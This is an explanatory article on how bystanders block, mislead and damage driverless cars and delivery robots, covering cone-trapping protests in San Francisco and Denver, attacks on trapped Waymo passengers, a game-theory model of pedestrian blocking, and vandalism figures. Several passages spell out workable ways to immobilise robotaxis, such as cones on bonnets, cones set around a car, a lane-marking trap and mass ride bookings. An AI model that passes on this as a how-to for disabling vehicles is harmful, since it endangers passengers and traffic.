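# How bystanders trick, block and damage robots and driverless cars, and how the machines should respond

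## How a driverless machine decides whom and what to obey

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A delivery robot is a smaller, slower machine that carries food or parcels along the pavement. Both work among members of the public who never agreed to deal with them, and some of those people block, damage or try to mislead the machines. The companies that run the machines, called operators here, cannot simply build them to ignore strangers, because strangers include police officers directing traffic and passers-by shouting warnings.

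Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have obeyed traffic cones that a bystander had no authority to place, but have also driven through cones that officially closed a lane. In autumn 2026 a man in Denver repeatedly trapped Waymo cars by setting cones around them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that this works because the cars' software treats cones as marking a no-go zone. Yet on 18 May of the same year, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a freeway lane and into active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator.

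A traffic cone looks the same whether a road crew or a bystander put it there. No sensor measures who placed it or why, so the software has to infer both from the scene.

### From sensors to steering

Roboticists describe a robot's basic sequence as sense, plan, act. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation system senses with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, which together cover the surroundings out to 500 metres. Cameras capture colour and writing, so the car relies on them to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from the reflections, by day or night. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and keeps working in rain and snow. External microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026).

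These sensors check one another, which makes some tricks harder. A photograph of a pedestrian may fool a camera, but lidar detects only a flat sheet. The sensors provide much less of a check on what a person or gesture means. Lidar can confirm that somebody is standing in the road with an arm raised, but it cannot read the badge that would indicate whether that person has authority to direct traffic.

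Perception software next turns the raw data into objects with positions and labels, such as "cyclist" or "cone". Prediction software estimates where each moving object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and the car's controls carry them out.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text together) that handles rare scenes requiring general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can flag that the car should turn round or take another route. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths. A separate validation layer checks those paths before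 the car follows them.

Other companies have merged the stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that a purely end-to-end design could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. If someone uses a traffic cone to trick a car whose software keeps an explicit list of objects, an engineer can look up whether the software registered the cone and which rule the cone triggered. A pure end-to-end network may have no such entry to inspect, and changing how the car treats cones means retraining the network.

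A delivery robot runs on the same principles with much lower stakes. Starship, which makes one of the common models, says its robot weighs about 80 pounds, travels at roughly 4 mph and has twelve cameras, radar and other distance sensors. According to the company, the robot slows down for an object beside it, stops completely for one in front, and does not cross a road when in doubt.

### Stopping, and asking a person

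When an automated vehicle cannot safely continue, it enters a minimal risk condition. CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an EU-funded glossary entry, defines this as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a broken front lidar might stop where it is.

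It is less clear whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term into the state that the driving system can reach, given its own limits, and the state that it ought to reach, given only the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane satisfies both definitions. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, stopping in the lane may be all the system can manage, but the car could still have rolled to the shoulder, so the system has failed. By the same test, a car with people standing on all sides has done as well as any driver could, but one that stays in a traffic lane because of a single stray cone, with room to go round, has failed even though it stopped gently and hit nobody.

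A driverless car can also request remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering. Waymo writes in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, an agent replies within seconds, and the car may reject the reply. The car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies. Tesla writes in the same collection that its staff may also drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

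In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is plenty if requests are rare and scattered, but it could be too few if many cars get stuck at once. Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity there is, because all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

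What to call these people is also disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that they are remote drivers "in a very real sense", though they lack full remote control. Some evidence supports him. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an agent. So a machine's decision about what to obey sometimes depends on the fallible judgment of a person looking at a video feed.

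### What a bystander can and cannot do

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a description of an attacker's resources. The attacker here is a bystander, someone near the machine in a public place who neither operates it nor uses it. Bystanders have little money and no access to the software, but they are physically present, which most computer criminals are not. They are also fairly anonymous, although a car's many cameras reduce that. They can keep trying, because they lose almost nothing by failing and another robotaxi will be along soon. Cars running the same software are also likely to make the same mistake. The seven cars in the Bay Area, for example, all went wrong on one day.

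Hacking is a different problem. A hacker breaks into a machine's computers or its network link, typically needs technical skill, and may reach a whole fleet from another country. The operator can respond by closing the hole. A bystander leaves the computers alone and changes the world around them, one machine at a time. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, calls attacks of this broad kind behaviour threats, because they corrupt what the robot decides to do while its hardware and software stay intact. (His category is wider than bystanders. It also takes in insiders, such as a nurse who deliberately teaches a care robot to lift patients painfully.)

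In one of his hypothetical examples, thieves keep placing cardboard boxes in the path of a domestic robot on its way home from a pharmacy. Each time, the robot correctly detects the obstacle and plans a way round it, until its detours lead it into an alley where the thieves can steal it. It is hard to point to a step at which the software malfunctioned.

Manipulation by bystanders takes four main routes, and legitimate signals and actions arrive by every one of them.

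| Route | Example of manipulation | Legitimate traffic on the same route |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a caution rule | Someone stands in front of a delivery robot to keep it from leaving | Pedestrians crossing, roadworks cones, barriers across a closed street |
| Damaging the body | Someone kicks a robot over | Passers-by freeing a stuck robot, an officer moving a car by hand |
| Deceiving perception | Someone puts up a picture that the software takes for a real object | Genuine road signs, traffic lights, a school bus's stop arm |
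| Issuing a false instruction | Someone with no authority waves a car through a red light | Hand signals from police and flaggers, sirens, spoken orders, written notices |

These routes affect different parts of the machine, so they need different defences. Better sensors help most against deception. In a small demonstration by Colledanchise, a commercial image-recognition service labelled a printout of a fire extinguisher as a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. A depth measurement would have shown that the object was flat. It would not help a delivery robot blocked by a person, because the robot has correctly detected the person and is following its rule to stop for people.

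False instructions are also difficult because the software may recognise a gesture correctly and still have no good evidence of whether the person making it has the right to give orders. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic turns out not to be a police officer. A car cannot simply ignore hand signals, however. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 partly because they failed to stay stopped for police.

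### Two ways of being wrong

A machine that judges signals can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means acting on a signal it should have ignored, as when a prankster's cone stops a car. False rejection means ignoring a signal it should have acted on, as when a car drives through a real lane closure.

Suppose an operator tries to stop pranks by changing the software so that only a row of three or more cones closes a lane. A prankster can no longer close a lane with one cone, but neither can a utility worker who has put one beside an open manhole, and the car may drive into the hole. Counting a single cone again protects the worker but also lets the prank work. With the same evidence, reducing the number of pranks the software obeys increases the number of real warnings it ignores, and vice versa. Only better evidence, such as a city's list of planned roadworks, can reduce both errors.

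Let *p* be the probability that a signal is legitimate, *A* the harm from obeying a false signal and *R* the harm from ignoring a real one. Obeying is the better choice when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which puts the threshold for *p* at *A*/(*A* + *R*). If ignoring a cone that marks a real closure is 99 times as bad as stopping for one placed as a prank (an invented figure), the car should obey whenever the chance that the cone is genuine exceeds 1%. This largely explains why robotaxis are so easy to stop. A sensible designer who thinks a needless stop does little harm and a missed warning does terrible harm will build a car that gives way to almost anything.

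A needless stop on a quiet street delays the passenger by a few minutes, but one in a freeway lane or in front of an ambulance can put lives at risk. The remedy in Waymo's freeway filing shifts toward caution, with updated software that slows a car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Cars should therefore miss fewer closures, but presumably they will also slow down more often for cones that don't mark one.

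School buses raise a similar conflict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. The filing also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Whether or not those features contributed to the problem, the two aims conflict, because a car that moves off quickly clears the way for a fire engine but endangers a child stepping off a bus.

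### Interference that is not an attack

Much of what people do to these machines comes from curiosity, kindness or confusion rather than a wish to mislead or harm them. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) mentions early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors, and describes passers-by in Tallinn who helped delivery robots out of the snow. Drivers can also block a robotaxi unintentionally in the "halting problem" that the paper discusses, where a self-driving car stops for no evident reason, other drivers cannot tell whether it is yielding, and the car starts to move just as they do.

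Accidents can also look like sabotage. When delivery robots from two companies, Serve and Coco, crashed into bus shelters two days apart, no bystander had caused either crash. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that Serve's chief executive blamed the simultaneous failure of three sensors and hard-to-see glass, while Coco cited dim light and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter.

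Justified intervention is the hardest case for a designer, because the person means to override the machine and is right to. During a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. No remote agent had helped. If the car had locked its controls against every stranger, the officer could not have moved it.

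Ordinary people can end up in the same position with less training. On 20 September 2026 an empty Waymo drove through a Denver farmers' market while vendors were setting up. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two accounts of how it got in. Organisers said it went round the barricades, while a local station reported that the barricades had been moved aside for vendors and the car followed one of them past a "Road Closed" sign. It hurt no one, but according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026), the people there did not know how to stop it. Their only option would have been to step in front of the car and rely on the same caution rule that pranksters exploit.

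## Blocking cars with cones, vehicles and bodies

In the summer of 2023 activists in San Francisco began stopping robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which they called coning. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transport, coned vehicles from Waymo and from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company.

### San Francisco, 2023

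A reporter from Mission Local (2023) spent the evening of 8 July with four members of the group. They carried cones in their bicycle baskets to a flat cycling route that driverless cars also used heavily, and stopped three cars before going home at eleven. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, though they noticed they had sometimes caught the same Cruise car more than once. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, credits the group with dozens of conings over a few months.

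Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any time and Cruise had 300 at night, so ten stops affected at most 2.5% of the two companies' cars on the road. But the group drew wide publicity, with about 4.6 million views on one tweet and interview requests from about 35 news outlets.

The members had rules to cone only empty cars and to keep away from bus stops and the middle of intersections, and they said they never took cones that marked real hazards. They broke the first rule by mistake at least once, when dark windows hid a woman inside a Waymo, who then swore at them. The rule about hazards is also hard to follow because, as one reader of Mission Local objected, workers often put out cones where the hazard is difficult to see, so a passer-by can't easily tell which cones are spare.

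The group timed its "Week of Cone" to coincide with a California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether both companies could charge fares across San Francisco at all hours. The commission later voted three to one to allow it. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a video in which the activists complained that the cars blocked buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. They also called the cars a surveillance nightmare and objected to companies using the city as a testing ground.

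The fire department also complained about the cars. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her staff had logged 66 incidents involving driverless cars since May 2022. Cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. KQED reports a separate figure from the police and fire departments of 55 cases in six months in which cars got in the way of rescue operations. Both figures exclude conings and cover incidents that activists did not cause, and these incidents gave the protest much of its force.

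But a coned car is also an obstacle. The city's transport agency shared the worry that disabled cars could hold up emergency crews and buses, so it said it did not endorse any action that might disable more of them. Waymo called coning vandalism, said the activists had misunderstood how its cars worked, and promised to notify the police. Cruise said that obstructing its cars risked congestion for residents, though it also told Taylor that the pranks had little effect on its fleet.

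### Why the car stays where it is

Neither company would tell NPR why a cone disabled its cars, so any explanation is partly inference. Two mechanisms are plausible, and both may have operated.

One explanation involves planning. A car can steer round a cone in the road or back away from it, but a cone on the bonnet moves with the car. Every possible path would therefore have an obstacle touching the front bumper from start to finish.

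The other possible explanation is that the cones block the cars' cameras, as Tangermann describes. A car with a partly blocked view may be unable to continue safely, and would then enter a minimal risk condition. This would fit Waymo's remark that the activists had the mechanism wrong, but the company did not say how the cones stop the cars.

Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that ordinary objects could make automated cars stop abruptly or in the middle of the road, partly because developers program them to be overly conservative. Wan worked with open-source data, so his results don't directly describe Waymo's or Cruise's software.

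Somebody had to lift the cone off to restart the car. A taxi driver could get out and do this in a few seconds, but a driverless car can't remove the cone itself, and a remote agent can see it on video but can't reach it. The activists said that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes, which is quick for a call-out but much longer than the few seconds it took to place the cone.

So better recognition would solve only part of the problem. Even if the software were certain that the cone on the car's bonnet was a prank, driving off might drop it under the wheels of the vehicle behind.

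### Denver, 2026

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026. By late November it had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police attribute them to one man. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press account of the police report, in which the man stops his own car in front of a Waymo, takes cones out of the boot and sets them around the Waymo so that it cannot move. He then throws eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat, and drives away.

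His silver Toyota Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. Tangermann suggests that the man may resent driverless competition. This guess is reasonable, but as of early December nobody had publicly identified him or heard his reasons.

Waymo took the egged cars out of service and put the cost of the 30 incidents at about $2,000. A company investigator reported seven of the attacks to the police, but the district attorney's office declined to file charges. "Because there was no damage, we don’t believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said. Prosecutors considered the case a civil matter but kept collecting evidence of possible damage, and said they and the City Attorney's Office would look for a legal way to make the man stop. On 3 December Stumpf reported that the question was still open.

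The office's stated reason addresses the eggs but not the cones and the Corolla, which took the cars out of use. San Francisco prosecutors did bring charges in a case that involved damage. In August 2025, the District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) announced four vandalism counts against Walker Reed Quinn, three of them for damage above $400. According to Hoodline (2025), the incidents had begun with cones on sensors and escalated to stamping through windscreens while passengers sat inside.

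The Denver case shows that one person with ordinary equipment could still trap the largest operator's cars repeatedly, three years after coning became famous. It doesn't show that nothing has improved since 2023. The San Francisco activists needed only one cone, while the Denver man used several, plus a Corolla stopped across the lane, which would hold up a human driver too. Perhaps one cone no longer works, or perhaps he never tried it. The useful measure would be how long each Waymo remained stuck after the Corolla had gone, when a human driver would simply have moved the cones, but neither Tangermann nor Stumpf reports this.

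Two similar-looking stunts used lane markings and ride bookings instead of physical obstacles such as cones or bodies. In 2017 the artist James Bridle drew a ring on the ground with a broken line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. A car that follows the rules for lane markings may cross into the ring but not out of it. In 2025 a prankster named Walz coordinated a mass order that sent dozens of Waymos to one street near Coit Tower in San Francisco. The cars were going where customers had asked them to go. A limit in the booking system could prevent such a mass order, but it wouldn't stop people from blocking cars with cones.

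### When somebody is inside

Safe Street Rebel tried to leave passengers alone. Other people have blocked cars in order to get at them.

In 2024 a woman who gave her name as Amina V. was riding in a Waymo when two men stood in front of it at a busy San Francisco intersection and demanded her phone number. KQED reported that a man had approached the car at a red light. She shouted repeatedly at the men to leave her alone, and the car stayed where it was. Its screen showed "We will help you shortly," according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. She reached support through the screen only after the men had left, and then got a prompt to say whether she was all right and needed the police.

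Earlier that year, somebody had tried to cover a Waymo's sensors on a rainy night while a couple was inside. Waymo advised passengers at the time to stay in the car "unless there's an urgent need to exit". Hoodline (2026) also lists a case in which vandals spray-painted a car with three women inside.

The attacks reported in 2026 were more violent. In January a man crossed in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, then turned back and screamed at them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Fulop called the emergency number and Waymo's support line. Waymo told him it would not order the car to leave while someone was standing nearby, and that he could not drive it himself. The attack lasted six minutes.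 According to The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder*, it ended when a crowd gathered, apparently on the attacker's side, and he wandered far enough away for the car to leave.

In May two vandals attacked a Waymo in the city's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. His account became public in July and is summarised in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). For about ten minutes, Watson could not sound the horn or persuade customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen in front of him. Waymo later refused to give him the car's video. The police had classed the attack as malicious mischief and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

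There is little sign that Waymo changed its approach between 2024 and 2026. Hoodline says the same protocol worked exactly as designed in the Fulop case, and Barmann wrote that the company "hasn't much addressed this safety issue".

Waymo does have good reasons to refuse to drive away. A remote agent sees the street through cameras and may miss somebody beside a wheel. If reporting an attack could make a car ignore the people in front of it, a malicious passenger could use the car as a weapon. Obeying a false report might kill someone, so by the reasoning in the previous section, Waymo would need very strong evidence before acting on one.

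That argument doesn't apply to the horn, because a passenger who sounds it without good cause only makes some noise. Misusing an alarm, flashing lights, or a support line that answers at once and calls the police would also do little harm. Operators could give passengers all of these without letting the car push through a person. Reversing away from an attacker is a harder case because it is safe only if the road behind is clear, but the car's sensors cover that direction too.

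### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the game to pedestrians and automated cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he observes that on most streets pedestrians yield even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), he concludes that cars designed to avoid risk will remove this fear, and that pedestrians "will be able to behave with impunity".

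A little algebra makes the argument exact. Suppose a person gains *b* by stepping out and having the car stop, and loses *h* if the car hits them. Let *q* be the chance, as the person sees it, that the car will not yield. Waiting on the kerb is worth zero. Stepping out is worth (1 − *q*)*b* − *qh* on average, which is positive when

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

With *b* = 10 and *h* = 10,000 (invented figures, like the others below), the threshold is about 0.1%. A person who thinks one driver in a hundred might not stop will stay on the kerb. If a car is known always to yield, *q* is zero, and anyone with something to gain will step out, however bad a collision would be.

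The inequality also helps explain why harassers choose cars that are already standing still. A car pulling away from a red light moves slowly and would probably bruise someone rather than kill them. If *h* drops to 90, the threshold rises to 10%. A man may therefore step in front of a stationary taxi despite some doubt about whether the driver will hold back, a doubt he needn't have with a Waymo.

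The model can also include an expected punishment *c*, the chance of being punished multiplied by the punishment's severity. When *q* is zero, physical danger no longer matters, and the person steps out if *b* is greater than *c*. With *b* still at 10, a punishment with a severity of 500 deters only if the chance of receiving it is above 2%. The Denver man had carried out about 30 attacks by early December without being charged for any of them.

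### Do people take advantage?

People don't seem to block driverless cars often enough to halt the service. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball imagined that a passenger would feel as if the car were driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. But Waymo's cars have now driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf. They probably couldn't do that if people forced them to stop on every block. The blockades that made the news involved few people, and one man carried out the whole Denver series.

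This evidence is indirect, because no operator publishes a count of the times people make its cars stop. Someone who crosses two seconds earlier because the approaching car is a Waymo will never appear in a police report. That person may not be doing anything wrong. A pedestrian who confidently uses a crosswalk in front of a robotaxi is exercising a right of way that human drivers often deny, and this lawful behavior is part of what the model predicts.

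Pedestrians may exploit automated cars less if they can't tell which cars are automated. Millard-Ball's analysis assumes that they can, but The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that a gradual rollout leaves them unsure. If human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time, automated cars always yield, and the two look identical, the average risk falls below the 0.1% threshold only once more than 90% of cars are automated. Today's robotaxis are easier to recognise because they have sensors on the roof and nobody at the wheel, but there may still be a human driver in the next lane.

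People may also doubt that the cars always yield. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes San Francisco residents who said that driverless cars had nearly hit them in crosswalks or failed to give way. One wrote that the cars "harass pedestrians in marked crosswalks by creeping up on us." These complaints don't measure how often this happens, but someone who believes them will put *q* well above zero, and the model predicts that they will wait.

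For most people *b* is small. Crossing a few seconds sooner isn't worth much, and many would be embarrassed to hold up a stranger's taxi for fun. The exceptions have a special reason to stop the car. The activists wanted publicity, and the men in front of Amina V.'s car wanted access to her.

Field experiments confirm that such people exist but don't show how common they are. Researchers have tested reactions with cars that only appear to be driverless. In the Ghost Driver method, described by Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, researchers use cheap materials and stagecraft to hide the driver from pedestrians at an intersection. Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, used a similar deception on public roads and filmed several people interfering with the car, in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive. They call this griefing, online gamers' word for harassing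 other players. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) offers only another forecast, that pedestrians will become bolder about breaking traffic rules and the cars will lose efficiency as a result.

The model seems to describe a motive that only a few people act on. They are still a serious problem for an operator, because one determined person can stop many cars.

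### Making the cars harder to block

The inequality suggests that an operator can discourage blocking by raising people's estimate of *q*, raising the expected penalty, or reducing what a blocker gains.

More assertive driving is an attempt to raise *q*, but it quickly becomes too dangerous for people on foot. Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who will never swerve, and automated cars cannot do that. With the figures above, fear alone would deter people only if they believed that the car would hit about one in every thousand who stepped out. If that belief were accurate and 10,000 people a day stepped in front of a fleet, it would hit ten of them a day, which no operator could defend and no regulator should allow.

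A car could bluff instead, by braking a little later than it needs to while still being able to stop. But people would learn that it stops. Safe Street Rebel's members were skilled at finding and stopping robotaxis after a few days of practice, and anyone who exposes the bluff once can post the video. The bluff would also frighten people who have every right to cross, including those who don't know the car is bluffing.

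Assertiveness makes more sense against other drivers. Meyhofer, an Uber manager quoted by Gizmodo Australia, said that motorists tailgated the company's self-driving cars and sometimes refused them their turn at four-way stops. Human drivers edge forward to claim their turn every day, and a mistake at that speed will usually only dent metal. The software still has to distinguish a driver who is jumping the queue from one who hasn't seen the car.

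Creeping towards a person is a milder version of the same idea. It may work on someone who is dawdling, but a harasser can see that the car is moving at walking pace and will stop before it touches him. The low speed that makes creeping acceptable also makes *h* small, which removes most of the threat. Some San Francisco residents also complained about the creeping.

Operators can reroute the rest of a fleet around a confrontation, though not a car that is already boxed in. The 2023 activists chose their location because the cars came by so predictably. They counted about eight in 45 minutes on one bike route, and on another night saw five Cruise cars in a row. Varying the routes would have made them wait longer for each car, and after the first stop an operator could have sent its other cars elsewhere. Rerouting does little for the passenger in the first car, and if operators leave an area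 for long, its residents lose the service because of somebody else's behaviour.

Recording is meant to deter attackers by raising the penalty they face. Robotaxis already carry enough cameras to film an attacker from several angles, and operators could use a loudspeaker to tell him he is being filmed. But Meyhofer remarked that people bullied Uber's cars even though they were on video. In Denver the police had pictures of the man and knew which company owned his car, and he still faced no charge. In Watson's case the footage probably existed, but neither he nor the police could get it. Announcing that the camera is running is likely to deter only people who expect somebody to use the recording. Operators could make the threat more credible by agreeing in advance to release footage to passengers who have been attacked.

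Moore and colleagues offer their own design principles against griefing, and describe them as speculative and intended to start a discussion. They cite a 2019 US patent application by Lawrenson and others for a system that detects when people are bullying an automated vehicle. Detection would help an operator call a crew or the police sooner, but it would not free the car.

Reducing *b* has had less attention, though it may be the most practical way to deter pranksters. A coned car makes a better photograph when it is stuck in the street with its lights flashing than when a crew clears it within a minute. Crews stationed near busy areas would get cars moving sooner. Remote agents might also do this by asking a willing passer-by to remove the cone, once they were confident that it wasn't marking a real hazard. People who want to frighten a passenger gain from the passenger's helplessness,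 which is another reason to provide a working horn and a person on the line.

Millard-Ball also describes two options for city planners. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. This would make the cars harder to block, but it would make things worse for everyone who walks. Or they could accept that pedestrians have gained an advantage over cars, give people on foot more of the street, and move drop-offs to the edges of busy commercial districts. Fewer robotaxis would then drive through the places where people can most easily step in front of them.

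## Kicking, tipping and burning machines, and why people do it

Most people who block a machine leave it in working order, but others kick it, tip it over, paint it or set it on fire. Delivery robots are the easiest targets because many are only about knee-high and they generally cannot get up by themselves after being tipped over.

### How often people damage delivery robots

The start-up Kiwibot used small wheeled robots to deliver burritos and bubble tea to university students in Berkeley, California. People reportedly vandalised the robots during about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries, or 2%. This figure has circulated since 2019, but Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* places it in 2020.

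The number comes from Kiwibot's chief executive, Felipe Chávez, and was reported in The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*, a first-person essay whose author admits to feeling the urge. The essay opens with a company email announcing that Kiwi was "no more", which referred to a winter break. The Spoon, a food-technology news site, dates the break to 15 December 2019, so Chávez probably gave the figure that month.

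The figure is rough because the essay doesn't explain what counted as vandalism or who reported it, and the number of deliveries is uncertain. In early November, The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don't Trap It* (2019) put the total at more than 60,000 over two years. Reaching 80,000 by mid-December would have taken a sudden surge in orders. If 60,000 is closer to the truth, the rate was 2.7%.

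The problem also looks bigger when incidents are counted per robot instead of per delivery. Kiwibot had about 100 robots in Berkeley in 2018, according to the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2018). If the fleet stayed that size, 1,600 incidents comes to 16 per robot. Wilkins notes that a robot costs $2,500 and concludes that the damage must add up quickly. But most incidents can't have destroyed a robot, or Kiwibot would have lost its fleet many times over. If the average repair cost $50 (an invented figure), vandalism would have added $1 to the cost of every delivery, which is a lot when the product is as cheap as a burrito.

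In spring 2026, executives at three larger companies played the problem down in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) and Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026). Their answers are hard to compare with Kiwibot's figure or with one another.

| Company | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot, 2019 | Deliveries with reported vandalism | About 1,600 of 80,000 (2%) |
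| Serve, 2026 | Trips with problems such as kicking, riding or defacing | Under 1% of 100,000 |
| Serve, 2026 | Deliveries not completed, for any reason | 11 of 10,000 (0.11%) |
| Starship, 2026 | Stolen robots | None in more than nine million deliveries |
| Coco, 2026 | Stolen robots | None |

If someone kicks a robot over and a passer-by sets it upright in time to deliver the food, Kiwibot's measure includes the incident but Serve's count of failed deliveries doesn't. Serve's 11 failures also include deliveries that failed because the robot fell over or had trouble with the infrastructure around it.

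Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Business Insider that people interfere so rarely that the company doesn't track it as a major metric. At Kiwibot's rate, Starship's nine million deliveries would have produced 180,000 incidents, too many for any company to overlook. So either Berkeley was unusually rough on robots or Kiwibot counted things that Starship ignores. Berkeley may well have been rough, since Chávez called it "a war zone" for robots, according to The Spoon.

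All these numbers come from companies with a business to promote, and they are hard to check against police records. Serve, for example, told Semafor that it calls the police or tries to identify an attacker only when the situation is dangerous. The figures also leave out what repairs cost, how long damaged robots stay out of service, and any streets that operators have learned to avoid.

### Philadelphia, Sheffield and Chicago, 2026

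Uber Eats began using Avride's robots in central Philadelphia in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that within weeks a pedestrian had sat on a robot during a delivery and somebody had scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Then, around midnight one Saturday, a passing karaoke trolley's security cameras recorded someone kicking over another robot. The robots cost about $10,000 each. The police didn't investigate either incident but said vandals could be charged with criminal mischief.

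By May, Avride acknowledged that its robots drew more attention in Philadelphia because they were new, but denied that the city had seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism compared with others. The company's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) included no figures for Philadelphia or anywhere else, and the comparison could hold even if vandalism was common in every city.

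In Sheffield, England, vandals covered two Uber Eats robots in paint, including the words "off our streets". Wilkins quotes the manufacturer, Starship, as saying it had reported the incidents to South Yorkshire police and took "this sort of criminal damage very seriously". Starship evidently treats a single attack as a crime, but it doesn't think the total number of attacks is worth tracking closely.

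Other American cities had more violent cases. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", had nearly 2.5 million views.

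The best-known damage in Chicago was caused by the robots themselves. About 100 operate there, and in March two crashed through the glass of bus shelters. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) records no injuries. Coco told Popular Science that none of its robots had hit a structure like this before in more than a million miles of deliveries. At the end of August, several Coco robots left their station, rerouted at the same moment and clogged a pavement. The company apologised and blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Residents can complain through the city's 311 service line, which has had a category for delivery robots since December 2025, as GRASP Lab notes. Those complaints could eventually show whether people attack robots more often where the robots cause more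 trouble.

### hitchBOT, the K5 and the burned Waymos

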